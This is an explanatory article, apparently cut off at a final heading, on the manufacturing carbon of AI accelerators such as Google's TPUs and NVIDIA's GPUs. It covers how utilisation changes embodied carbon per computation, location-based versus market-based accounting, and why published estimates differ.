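# GPU utilisation and the manufacturing carbon of AI accelerators

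## Embodied carbon, utilisation and the meaning of carbon payback

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Making an accelerator emits greenhouse gases, and so does generating the electricity to run it. An operator can change the running emissions from day to day, but the manufacturing emissions are fixed once the chip is made. Low utilisation, meaning that accelerators sit idle or work well below their capacity, therefore raises the manufacturing emissions per computation as well as the financial cost.

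Suppose two identical accelerators each stay in service for six years, and making each one emitted 600 kg of greenhouse gas. One is busy 30% of the time and the other 60%, and both run at the same speed while busy. The first works for about 15,800 hours, which comes to 38 g of manufacturing emissions per working hour. The second works for about 31,600 hours, which comes to 19 g. Doubling the time in use halves the manufacturing emissions per hour of work, but the total from making the two chips is 1,200 kg however much they are used.

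The percentages are realistic. In *Sustainable AI*, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2021) assumed average utilisation of 30–60% for AI servers at Facebook (now Meta). The meaning of such a figure depends on how utilisation is measured, since a chip can be in use all day and still perform only a small share of its maximum operations per second.

### Embodied and operational carbon

Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted by making, transporting and disposing of hardware. Operational carbon comes from generating the electricity that the hardware and its cooling use. Published figures for embodied carbon may cover different things, because studies differ in what they include. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows five models of Google's TPU from raw materials to disposal and adds a share of the data-centre building. *Toward Sustainable HPC*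 (Li, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2023), a study of supercomputers, models only the production of the components.

The unit for both kinds is carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as a given mix of gases. Chip factories use fluorinated gases, so counting only carbon dioxide would miss part of the factories' effect on the climate. "Carbon" in this field is usually shorthand for CO2e.

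The common measure of an accelerator's work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 314,000 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). Chip makers' data sheets list peak speed, in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Spreading embodied carbon over a chip's work requires the total number of FLOP it performed, which can't be determined from its peak speed alone.

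Companies report operational carbon in two ways. GHG Protocol, whose standards underlie much corporate emissions reporting, defines both in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the grid where it operates. The market-based method assigns emissions according to the electricity the company has contracted to buy, so buying clean energy lowers the figure. Companies must report the location-based figure, and also the market-based figure wherever contractual information exists.

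Google's 2023 figures show how much location-based and market-based emissions can differ. The company's location-based factor was 366 g CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Schneider and colleagues subtracted 231 g for its clean-energy purchases, which left a market-based factor of 135 g. The same server, drawing 1,000 kWh to do the same work, therefore emitted 366 kg by the first method and 135 kg by the second. The gap was wider in 2025, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported company-wide emissions from purchased electricity of 15.1 million tonnes location-based and 2.8 million tonnes market-based in its *Schedule of Select Environmental Metrics*, a ratio of more than five to one.

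The market-based method is also disputed. Current rules let a company match its consumption against clean energy generated at any hour of the same year and anywhere in the same market, which can be very large (the United States and Canada count as one). Schneider and colleagues calculate that Google's 2023 factor would have been 212 g instead of 135 g if it had to match its purchases hour by hour and closer to the point of use. The GHG Protocol proposed hourly matching for large organisations in a consultation that ran from October 2025 to January 2026. The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, with little support for the proposal, and in July 2026 the standards board sent the market-based method back for further work.

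The choice of accounting method changes embodied carbon's share of total emissions. Over six years of service, electricity accounts for about 90% of a TPU's emissions by the location-based method and about 70% by the market-based one. The embodied share therefore rises from about 10% to about 30%, even though manufacturing emissions are the same. The location-based figure is more useful for engineering decisions. As Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting*, the engineers who tune a workload have no say in which power contracts the data-centre owner signs.

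### Amortisation is bookkeeping

Amortisation means spreading embodied carbon over the hours a machine serves or the work it does. Under the corporate standard that Google follows, a company instead enters all the emissions from a hardware purchase in the first year of use, even though the machine lasts about six years. A life-cycle study spreads the same emissions over all six years. Schneider and colleagues identify this difference as the main reason why hardware manufacturing made up about 32% of Google's reported emissions for 2023 but only about 25% of the lifetime emissions of its AI hardware. The corporate total also includes consumer devices and other things unrelated to AI. A fast-growing company reports higher annual emissions under the corporate standard than it would with amortisation, because it keeps entering new machines in full.

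Software Carbon Intensity, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024, amortises hardware's embodied carbon by giving each workload a share in proportion to the time and resources it reserves. A job that reserves a GPU for ten hours takes on ten hours' worth of embodied carbon, even if the GPU spends half that time waiting for data. If the team fixes the delay and the job finishes in five hours, its share falls by half. The carbon for the other five hours goes to the next job, or is left unassigned if the server sits idle, because the standard excludes idle servers.

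Amortising manufacturing emissions is useful because comparing two chips, or two ways of training a model, requires a figure for those emissions per unit of work. But it is a mistake to treat a fall in that figure as a fall in emissions.

### Two things called payback

Writers on computing often say that a well-used machine "pays back" or "pays off" its embodied carbon. These phrases describe two different processes, only one of which saves carbon.

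Payback sometimes just means amortisation. An accelerator that is busy 60% of the time is said to "pay back" its manufacturing emissions faster than one that is busy 30% of the time, because each hour of work carries a smaller share of them. Higher utilisation doesn't recover any of those emissions, which are fixed when the operator buys the hardware. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of payback reasoning to the sunk-cost fallacy in economics, where people let money they have already spent sway a decision about what to do next.

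The mistake can raise emissions when a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, chooses between an old server and a new one. The old server often has less embodied carbon but uses more electricity for the same work, so a score that adds a share of embodied carbon to the carbon from electricity may favour it. The operator then uses more electricity without avoiding any embodied carbon, because both servers already exist. Bashir and colleagues studied such cases with ordinary processors, not accelerators, and found that scheduling by the combined score could raise a data centre's total emissions. This happened at moderate levels of utilisation, where the scheduler has a real choice of machines. They recommend that scheduling, which happens over seconds to days, aim to reduce operational carbon alone. They would consider embodied carbon in procurement, which happens over months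 to years, because a company can still decide not to buy. Wiesner and colleagues agree but add that counting only operational carbon gives customers little reason to reserve less hardware, even though reservations are one of the things that lead operators to buy more.

The other usage concerns replacing an old machine with a more efficient one that does the same work with less electricity. Payback is the time the new machine takes to avoid as many emissions, through the electricity it saves, as were produced in making it. Li and colleagues examined this for upgrades between generations of NVIDIA GPU. On a grid at 400 g CO2e per kilowatt-hour, payback took less than half a year. At 20 g, about the level of hydropower, it took roughly five years or more, because each kilowatt-hour saved avoided far less carbon. *SCARIF* (2024), a method for estimating the emissions of servers with accelerators,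 gives an example in which a 2020 server replacing a 2017 one does not break even within the four years vendors expect a server to last.

Replacing an old machine with a more efficient one can yield a real carbon saving, but only relative to a world in which the old machine kept running. The factory's emissions remain in the atmosphere. Utilisation affects the payback time because a more efficient chip saves electricity mainly when it has work to do, and Li and colleagues found that lightly used GPUs took longer to break even. The claim that higher utilisation pays back the embodied carbon sooner can therefore be true of a replacement, but it is false of an accelerator considered alone. Li and colleagues use "amortize" for the replacement case, while others use it for spreading a past emission over more work. It is clearer to keep "amortisation" for the spreading and "carbon payback" for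 the break-even point of a replacement.

### Where accelerators spend their time

Whether low utilisation is avoidable depends on what the accelerators are used for. Wu and colleagues divide model development into four phases, and Facebook built its infrastructure for each phase with a different goal.

In data processing, engineers collect data and extract the features a model will learn from, and the systems have to store and deliver data efficiently. In experimentation, researchers try out many algorithms, model designs and training methods at once, and the infrastructure should save the researchers' time. In training, a design that looks promising is fitted to full production data, which is larger and more recent. The goal is throughput, the amount of training done per unit of time. In inference, the finished model answers requests. This also requires throughput, but with a limit on how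 long the slowest answers may take.

Experiments and production training can run the same code on the same kind of chip, but they differ in size and purpose. In Facebook's research cluster, half of all experiments took no more than 1.5 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU for one day), and 99% took no more than 24. The median production training job took 2.96 GPU-days and the 99th percentile was 125. Typical jobs are not far apart in size, but the largest production jobs are about five times the size of the largest experiments, excluding a few research models that needed more than 500 GPU-days. Facebook also retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week. Making such a job more efficient brings a benefit every time it runs, whereas an experiment may run once and be discarded.

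The contrast is sharper at companies that build large language models. The final training run, which produces the public model, may occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for months, and engineers work to keep them busy throughout. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging as reasons that experiments use GPUs less fully. It also estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the research budget at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If experiments do use GPUs less fully, final runs account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending.

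The balance between phases has changed since 2021, when Facebook's AI power capacity was divided roughly 10:20:70 among experimentation, training and inference. That split left out data processing, which used about 31% of the energy for one of Facebook's recommendation models, slightly more than experimentation and training together. It also reflects a company whose models made trillions of predictions a day for billions of users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, based on press reports of investor documents that partly relied on projections. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other. The comparison is rough because power capacity and spending are different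 measures, but experimentation and training took up 30% of Facebook's AI capacity in 2021 and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so under-use in those phases matters more now.

### The claim from 2021

Wu and colleagues gave the argument for high utilisation its best-known form. They reported that more than half of Facebook's emissions came from its value chain of suppliers and manufacturers, so every component entering its data centres carried a large amount of embodied carbon. GPUs, however, could be "severely under-utilized" during both experimentation and training. They concluded that "maximizing accelerator utilization is a must" to amortise the upfront carbon of every accelerator. They repeated the sentence in the version for the 2022 MLSys conference, which also explains how they amortise in the bookkeeping sense, charging embodied carbon to a task by the fraction of the hardware's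 lifetime that the task takes up.

They supported the claim with an estimate for one workload, training a language model for translation. As GPU utilisation rose to 80%, the workload's total footprint fell about threefold, with both embodied and operational carbon declining. They also expected embodied carbon to become the dominant part of AI's footprint, but this depended on the accounting method. They estimated that embodied carbon was about 30% of the total on a location-based count, and it dominated only after they credited Facebook's solar and other carbon-free energy. They based the embodied figure on an Apple desktop computer because hardly any life-cycle data on GPUs existed.

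The claim follows almost arithmetically for emissions per unit of work, as the two accelerators at 30% and 60% illustrate. But higher utilisation cuts total emissions only if an operator who gets more work out of each accelerator then buys fewer of them, or at least doesn't use so much more electricity that the gain disappears. Wu and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty, writing that letting several jobs share an accelerator spreads its embodied carbon further but may increase operational carbon.

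## How much carbon is emitted in making an accelerator

Wu and colleagues used an Apple desktop as a stand-in for an AI accelerator, but figures for accelerators now exist. Google published the first in 2025, for its TPUs, and NVIDIA and several research groups have since produced figures for GPUs. These range from about 60 kg CO2e per chip for a small graphics card to 1,101 kg for Google's most carbon-intensive TPU. The hardware differs, but much of the variation comes from how much other equipment each study counts with the chip.

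### Where the emissions arise

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds many copies of a circuit before cutting them into separate chips, or dies. Most of the factory's emissions come from the electricity that runs its machines and the gases that etch and coat the silicon. Some of these gases, such as sulphur hexafluoride, contain no carbon but warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Factories destroy most of these gases before they escape.

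Estimates of this stage usually start from the area of the die. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonClarity*, work from four quantities: the electricity a factory uses per square centimetre of die, the carbon intensity of that electricity, the gases it releases per square centimetre, and the yield, meaning the share of dies that work. Leaving raw materials aside, the carbon per working die is roughly

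area × (electricity per cm² × carbon intensity + gases per cm²) ÷ yield.

Dividing by the yield spreads the emissions of the faulty dies over the good ones. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. In the simple model Chen and colleagues use, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. With one defect for every 10 cm², the yield is about 90% for a 1 cm² die and about 45% for an 8 cm² die, which is about the size of a large GPU die.

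Newer manufacturing processes, which produce finer circuits, also emit more per square centimetre. Chen and colleagues calculate an average of 1.18 kg for the older 28-nanometre process and 2.52 kg for the 7-nanometre process used to make TPU v4. Emissions also depend on the local electricity supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, attributes about half of its emissions to purchased electricity. Schneider and colleagues note that most manufacturing emissions occur in the Asia-Pacific region, where clean electricity is scarcer than at Google's data centres.

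In NVIDIA's figures, however, memory is the largest source. Accelerators need fast access to a lot of data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die. NVIDIA sells many of its data-centre GPUs on baseboards of eight. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* attributes 42% of such a board's emissions to memory, 25% to the GPUs and other chips, and 18% to cooling parts. For the newer HGX B200, NVIDIA gives 49%, 28% and 12%. Circuit boards, connectors and other small parts make up 5–6% of each total, and final assembly makes up most of the rest.

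Packaging joins the die and the memory stacks, typically on a thin slab of silicon called an interposer. Google and NVIDIA both count emissions from packaging, but neither publishes a separate figure for them.

The accelerator also needs a host server, with an ordinary processor, memory and a network card. Delivering the finished machine to a data centre and constructing the data centre also cause emissions. NVIDIA's figures cover emissions only up to the factory gate and exclude the host, the delivery and the building, while Google's include all three.

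### How a life-cycle assessment works

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's emissions from raw materials to disposal. It first has to define one unit of the product. Schneider and colleagues use one AI machine, made up of a host tray and one or two accelerator trays with four TPUs each. They leave out racks, separate storage servers and the network equipment that links machines, so their totals don't cover everything a large training cluster needs.

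The next step is to list everything in the machine. Google's team started from parts lists and supplier data, and took trays apart where these left gaps. For the chips, they used a "virtual fab" from imec, a Belgian microelectronics research centre. The virtual fab models a chip factory step by step from its process recipes and tools. The team entered the details of Google's own chips, including die size, yield, country of production and the share of gases the factory destroys. For metal parts, they combined suppliers' data on materials and scrap with commercial databases of emissions per kilogram of metal. Finally, they converted each gas to CO2e according to its warming effect over 100 years and added up the results.

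Making one accelerator tray for the TPU v5e, for example, emits 747 kg, and making the host tray emits 782 kg, so a machine with two accelerator trays comes to about 2,277 kg. Transport adds 471 kg, which is high for machines of this size because the chips and circuit boards are flown across the ocean. Dividing by the machine's eight TPUs gives 344 kg each. Each TPU's share of the building adds 59 kg, for a total of 402 kg after rounding. Recycling could offset up to 4% of embodied emissions, but Schneider and colleagues did not subtract this.

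Google spreads the emissions from constructing a data centre over 20 years and divides each year's share among the machines according to their electricity use. In the published figures, this comes to about 0.4 kg of emissions per watt of a machine's average power over six years of service. This method therefore assigns more of the building's carbon to a chip that draws more power, even if the chip takes up no more floor space.

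The table gives the results for the five TPUs in kg CO2e. The "TPU" column includes the accelerator tray and its delivery, and the "host" column includes the host's delivery.

| Version | Deployed | TPUs per host | TPU | Host | Building | Total per chip | Total per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 2020 | 8 | 208 | 119 | 59 | 386 | 3,088 |
| v5e | 2023 | 8 | 238 | 106 | 59 | 402 | 3,216 |
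| v6e | 2024 | 8 | 323 | 260 | 109 | 692 | 5,536 |
| v4 | 2020 | 4 | 366 | 210 | 117 | 693 | 2,772 |
| v5p | 2023 | 4 | 585 | 299 | 218 | 1,101 | 4,404 |

Google designed the v4i, v5e and v6e for a broad range of training and inference, and the v4 and v5p for fast training of large language models. Across the five, the host accounts for 26–38% of embodied carbon and the building for 15–20%.

The v6e's total is 72% higher than the v5e's, and more than half of the increase comes from the host. The host's emissions per chip rose from 106 to 260 kg, mainly because Google tripled the host's ordinary memory from 512 to 1,536 gigabytes to support training large language models. The rest of the increase comes from changes to the accelerator itself, including twice as much HBM, and from a larger share of the building.

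The accelerator was the main cause of the v5p's increase. Manufacturing emissions for the TPU and its memory rose 80% over the v4, with emissions from the HBM up 95% and those from the die up 70%. HBM capacity tripled, from 32 to 96 gigabytes, but its emissions less than doubled because newer memory stores more data per square centimetre of silicon. The v5p's host also has a much larger processor die and a network card with three times the emissions. The machine draws nearly twice as much power, so its share of the building's emissions nearly doubled. Total manufacturing emissions rose for both chips, but emissions per computation fell because the chips are much faster than their predecessors.

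### Figures for GPUs

NVIDIA puts the carbon footprint of the HGX H100 baseboard at 1,312 kg CO2e, or 164 kg for each of its eight GPUs, and that of the HGX B200 at 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU. The B200 figure comes from the newer summary, dated July 2025. NVIDIA's sustainability report for fiscal year 2026 mentions only these two product footprints. Outside reviewers checked both against the ISO standard for product carbon footprints, but outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the summaries don't give die sizes, yields or the details of the calculation.

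The B200 board's total is 73% higher than the H100's. Most of the increase comes from memory, whose emissions rose from 546 to 1,123 kg as capacity grew from 640 to about 1,440 gigabytes. NVIDIA nevertheless advertises a 24% reduction in embodied carbon between the two boards, because it measures carbon per unit of computation, which fell from 0.66 g to 0.50 g per exaFLOP. These figures assume very favourable conditions, as they match about four years of uninterrupted work at the data sheet's peak speed, which applies only when half of certain values in the calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

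To estimate the footprint of an NVIDIA A100, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, dismantled the card, sorted the pieces into groups and measured the chemical elements in each group. They attribute 81% of the climate impact of making the card to the GPU chip. The measurements changed their carbon estimate only modestly but raised their estimate of mineral and metal depletion by 33%. This is expected, because a teardown can measure metals such as the copper in a heat sink, but a chip's emissions come largely from the electricity and gases used to make it, which leave little trace in the finished product.

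*Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a wider assessment for ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, shares two researchers with the A100 study. It puts the embodied emissions of eight graphics cards at 60 to 150 kg each, including distribution and disposal but not the server. The 40 GB A100 comes to 126 kg. The main chip is the largest source, as in the A100 study, but ADEME includes the GPU's memory in that category. Memory and other chips together make up 67% of NVIDIA's total for the H100 board and 78% for the B200 board, so the studies agree better than their headline percentages suggest.

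*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates the carbon footprint of making 174 professional cards that NVIDIA released between 2013 and 2024. Each estimate is based on the area of the GPU die, the amount of memory, and a fixed 33 kg for everything else. A typical card's footprint rose from about 50 kg to about 200 kg over the period. Memory capacity grew by around 30% a year, and memory became the largest source of emissions. Using sales estimates from Epoch AI, the paper also estimates a total footprint of about 698,000 tonnes for the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000 tonnes.

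The formula gives 123 kg for the A100, close to ADEME's 126 kg. However, it takes its values for memory and for the fixed 33 kg from ADEME's work, so some agreement is expected.

Falk et al. and Morand et al. both use an attributional method, which assigns each card its share of the emissions from existing production. This method doesn't estimate how much global emissions would fall if somebody bought one fewer card, which is harder to work out and depends on how manufacturers respond to demand.

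### Why the estimates disagree

Before manufacturers published any data, researchers had to guess. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues used 150 kg per GPU in their 2023 estimate for the language model BLOOM. Schneider and colleagues trace this number to a source that called it an "arbitrary carbon footprint value", and they note that their own results for TPUs, 208 to 585 kg, are 1.5 to 4 times higher. But those results include the accelerator tray and its delivery. For a GPU alone, the guess was quite good, since it lies between ADEME's 126 kg for the A100 and NVIDIA's 164 kg for the H100.

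Wu and colleagues used an Apple workstation with two graphics cards to represent a whole GPU server. The workstation's embodied carbon was about 2,000 kg, or 1,808 kg according to Schneider and colleagues. Google's machines come to between 2,300 and 4,670 kg, excluding the building, and average 1.7 times the Apple-based figure. Estimates based on the workstation are therefore probably too low for a modern AI server.

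Estimates for ordinary servers also disagree. *SCARIF* compares two estimates for one configuration of the Dell R740. The estimate from PAIA, a commercial tool that Dell, HP and Lenovo use for complete servers, is 2.26 times as high as the one from ACT, a research model that counts processors, memory and storage. About four-fifths of the gap comes from different figures for the same storage drives, rather than from the parts that ACT leaves out, such as the mainboard, power supplies and fans. In a second configuration with much less storage and memory, the omitted parts matter far more, and PAIA's estimate is 6.8 times as high as ACT's.

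The manufacturers' own reports vary even more, from 423 to 15,593 kg per server. The top figure is for a Lenovo model whose mainboard alone accounts for 15,167 kg. HP's highest figure is 3,880 kg, so the full range is of little use for estimating the figure for a typical server.

Estimates for the same GPU can also differ when the boundaries are similar. Morand and colleagues estimate 225 kg for an H100, while NVIDIA estimates 164 kg. The biggest difference is in memory, at 176 kg against 68 kg, partly because the two estimates use different memory capacities. Morand and colleagues' formula assigns about 1.84 kg to each gigabyte, so 176 kg corresponds to a card with 96 gigabytes, whereas each GPU on NVIDIA's board has 80. At 80 gigabytes, the formula gives a total of about 197 kg, which removes nearly half of the difference between the two totals.

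Memory also accounts for most of the remaining difference. NVIDIA's figure works out to 0.85 kg per gigabyte, less than half the formula's value. Morand and colleagues apply the average storage density for 2015–2021 to every card, which probably overstates emissions from the H100's denser memory. For the GPU itself, the formula gives a lower figure than NVIDIA, 16 kg against 41.5 kg. The formula relies on data for older Intel processors, and NVIDIA's category also includes networking and other chips.

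NVIDIA's memory figure may still be wrong. The company says it collected suppliers' data for components that make up more than 90% of each board by weight, but a heat sink can weigh far more than a memory stack and cause much lower emissions. NVIDIA doesn't name memory among the components for which it has such data, although memory is the largest item in both footprints.

Estimates of the carbon emitted in making even a single die vary widely. Chen and colleagues calculate a distribution, and for the 7-nanometre process the 95th percentile is 4.13 kg per square centimetre, about 1.6 times the average. The largest cause of the variation is the factory's energy use, which falls as a process matures. At 28 nanometres, energy efficiency improved by a factor of 2.6 in the first three years of mass production. Yield matters most for large dies. For a server processor on a single 777 mm² die, the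 95th percentile was 51 kg, but splitting the design into four smaller dies reduced it to 29 kg.

These ranges apply only to the die. If making the GPUs and other chips on the H100 board emitted 1.6 times as much carbon as NVIDIA estimates, the board's total would rise by about 15%. Including the host and the building makes a much bigger difference. For example, it more than doubles the figure for the TPU v6e.

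Google and NVIDIA both rely on imec's model of chip production, so agreement between their figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. Chen and colleagues also draw on imec's data, so an error in the model would affect all three. They report that imec's published values for the same processes differed by up to 1.45 times between 2020 and 2023.

### Comparable figures

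NVIDIA's figures exclude the host and the building, which have to be included for a fair comparison with Google's TPUs. In Google's eight-chip machines, the host adds 106 to 260 kg per chip. For the building, Google's figure of 0.4 kg per watt gives 280 kg for an H100 at 700 W, the typical power on NVIDIA's sheet, and 400 kg for a B200 at its maximum of 1,000 W. The totals are roughly 550 to 700 kg for an H100 and 790 to 940 kg for a B200, excluding delivery. The building shares are probably too high, since Google found that the rated power of its TPUs was two to six times the average power they actually used. Even so, with the host and building included, both GPUs fall within the range of the TPUs.

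| Hardware | Source | What the figure covers | kg CO2e per chip | kg CO2e per board or server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | ADEME, as given by Morand and colleagues | Card only | 126 | – |
| H100 | Morand and colleagues | Card only, from a formula | 225 | – |
| HGX H100 | NVIDIA | Eight-GPU baseboard up to the factory gate | 164 | 1,312 |
| HGX B200 | NVIDIA | Eight-GPU baseboard up to the factory gate | 284 | 2,274 |
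| Five TPUs | Schneider and colleagues | Accelerator, tray and delivery | 208–585 | – |
| Five TPUs | Schneider and colleagues | The same, plus the host server | 327–884 | 2,300–4,670 |
| Five TPUs | Schneider and colleagues | The same, plus a share of the building | 386–1,101 | 2,772–5,536 |
| GPU server | Wu and colleagues | Apple workstation as a stand-in | – | about 2,000 |

For a decision about the GPU board alone, such as whether to replace one in an existing server, the relevant range is 160 to 285 kg per GPU. For an accelerator in service, including its host, delivery and share of the building, a reasonable range is 400 to 1,100 kg per chip. The 600 kg assumed for the two accelerators at 30% and 60% use is within this second range.

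## How utilisation changes the manufacturing carbon behind each computation

An accelerator in service carries roughly 400 to 1,100 kg of embodied carbon. How much of this falls on each computation depends on how many computations the chip performs before it retires. That number is the product of the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it achieves on average, and the length of its service life. The embodied carbon per operation is therefore

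E ÷ (P × U × L),

where E is the embodied carbon in grams, P is the peak rate in FLOP/s, U is the utilisation and L is the service life in seconds.

Utilisation in this formula is the arithmetic a chip performs over its service life, including idle hours, as a share of the most it could perform in that time. It depends on both time in use and speed. A chip in use 80% of the time at a quarter of its peak speed has a utilisation of 20%, as does one in use 40% of the time at half its peak speed. If the two chips are otherwise identical, they have the same embodied carbon per operation.

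### Halving utilisation doubles the carbon

Google's TPU v5p has a peak rate of 459 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP is 10^12 operations) and embodied carbon of 1,101 kg, including its host and its share of the building. If it ran at full speed for six years, or about 189 million seconds, the chip would perform about 86,900 exaFLOP, with 12.7 g of embodied carbon per exaFLOP. The table shows this figure at more realistic levels of utilisation.

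| Utilisation | Operations in six years (exaFLOP) | Embodied carbon (g CO2e per exaFLOP) | Saving from one more percentage point (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,700 | 127 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 17,400 | 63 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 34,800 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 69,500 | 16 | 0.2 |

Halving a GPU's utilisation doubles the embodied carbon of each operation. The carbon saved per operation by each extra percentage point is roughly inversely proportional to the square of utilisation, so raising utilisation from 10% to 11% saves almost 60 times as much as raising it from 80% to 81%.

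One extra percentage point of utilisation adds about 870 exaFLOP to the lifetime output of any v5p, however busy it already is, so an operator needn't always start with the least used chips. A fleet's embodied carbon per operation is its total embodied carbon divided by its total operations. Two v5p chips at 10% and 50% have an average utilisation of 30%, which gives 42 g per exaFLOP. Averaging their separate figures of 127 g and 25 g would give 76 g, which is far too high because it gives equal weight to the lightly used chip, which performs only a sixth of the operations.

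The formula is accurate only if harder work doesn't shorten a chip's life. It also counts all operations equally, although some are more useful than others. Suppose engineers rewrite a training program so that it needs 10% fewer operations but occupies the same hardware for just as long. The job's share of the manufacturing emissions stays the same, but the carbon per operation rises by 11%. Carbon per operation is a good way to compare hardware doing similar work, but carbon for the whole job is a better measure of a change in software.

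### Compute carbon intensity

Google counts the operations its chips perform instead of assuming a utilisation rate. Schneider and colleagues call the resulting measure compute carbon intensity (CCI), the grams of CO2e emitted per exaFLOP performed. It has an embodied part and an operational part.

An internal counter records each TPU's operations for every five-minute interval, and sensors in the power supplies record how much electricity the machine draws. To calculate operational emissions, the researchers take average energy use from a representative month, such as October 2024, extend it over six years, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and multiply by the emissions per kilowatt-hour.

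For the v5p, the embodied part is 58 g per exaFLOP. The chip and its share of the host use 1.65 kWh per exaFLOP, which adds 605 g by the location-based method or 225 g by the market-based one. The total is therefore 663 g or 283 g.

Multiplying a job's operation count by CCI gives an estimate of its emissions. Training GPT-3 takes about 314,000 exaFLOP, so training it on v5p chips would emit about 89 tonnes by the market-based method, including 18 tonnes of embodied emissions. If the same chips had twice the utilisation over their lives, the embodied part would fall to 9 tonnes.

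Such estimates go out of date because CCI depends on workloads and electricity supply as well as the chip. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives an updated market-based figure of 265 g for the v5p, which reduces the estimate for GPT-3 to 83 tonnes.

### The utilisation implied by Google's figures

Google doesn't publish the utilisation of its TPUs, but it can be calculated from the embodied part of CCI. Dividing the v5p's 1,101 kg of manufacturing carbon by its embodied CCI of 58 g per exaFLOP gives about 19,000 exaFLOP over six years, an average of 100 TFLOP/s, or about 22% of the chip's peak. The same calculation for all five TPUs gives the following results.

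| TPU | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Embodied carbon (kg) | Embodied CCI (g per exaFLOP) | Implied average rate (TFLOP/s) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 138 | 386 | 114 | 18 | 13% |
| v5e | 197 | 402 | 103 | 21 | 10.5% |
| v6e | 918 | 692 | 38 | 96 | 10.5% |
| v4 | 275 | 693 | 79 | 46 | 17% |
| v5p | 459 | 1,101 | 58 | 100 | 22% |

These low percentages don't measure how well Google runs its training jobs, because the fleet data combine development with serving, where chips may spend time waiting for users' requests. A utilisation of 22% could come from a chip in use 44% of the time at half speed, or 80% of the time at just over a quarter of its full speed. Google publishes only relative figures for time in use, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

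The percentages also depend on the number format. TPUs can use numbers of different widths, and narrower formats are usually faster. CCI counts every operation equally, whatever its format, but the peak rates in the table are for a 16-bit format. Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, has a peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to Jouppi and colleagues. An achieved rate that counts as 40% utilisation against the 16-bit peak would therefore count as 20% against the 8-bit peak.

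Newer TPUs tend to be busier than older ones, which makes them look more efficient than their hardware alone would. To compare the chips fairly, Schneider and colleagues grouped their observations by duty cycle, the share of time in which a chip is in use at all. Within each group, they gave more weight to the TPU versions that appeared less often. If 30% of the machines in a group were v4 and 70% were v5p, each v4 observation received a weight of 3.3 and each v5p observation a weight of 1.4. After weighting, the v4 and v5p had the same average duty cycle, and so did the v4i, v5e and v6e.

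Evening out the duty cycles made a large difference to the v6e's figures. Before the adjustment, its duty cycle was 1.47 times the v4i's and it performed 7.5 times as many operations per second. After the adjustment, it performed 5.4 times as many. The v6e's implied utilisation of 10.5% therefore reflects the adjusted duty cycles, and the real machines were probably busier than that.

Despite these complications, the implied utilisation figures help explain why embodied carbon per operation fell by 63% between the v5e and the v6e. Utilisation was the same for both, so the whole improvement came from the hardware, whose peak speed rose by a factor of 4.7 while its embodied carbon rose by a factor of only 1.7.

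Embodied CCI fell from 79 g for the v4 to 58 g for the v5p for a different reason, mostly because the v5p achieved a larger share of its peak speed. Its peak speed was 67% higher than the v4's and its embodied carbon was 59% higher, so these two changes nearly cancelled out. At the v4's utilisation of 17%, the v5p would have had an embodied CCI of about 75 g. The weighting had already equalised time in use, so the v5p must have run closer to its peak while it was working.

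Utilisation also accounts for much of the gap between Google's figures and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA advertises 0.66 g of embodied carbon per exaFLOP for the H100, while the v5p's figure is 58 g, nearly 90 times as high. NVIDIA counts only 164 kg per GPU, and its figure implies about 248,000 exaFLOP over the chip's life, 13 times as many as an average v5p performs. If an H100 served for six years at the v5p's 22% utilisation, measured against a peak speed that doesn't rely on skipping zeros, it would perform about 41,000 exaFLOP. With 550 to 700 kg of embodied carbon, including the host and building, this comes to 13 to 17 g per exaFLOP, which is still well below the v5p's figure but more than 20 times what NVIDIA advertises.

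### Facebook's 2021 model

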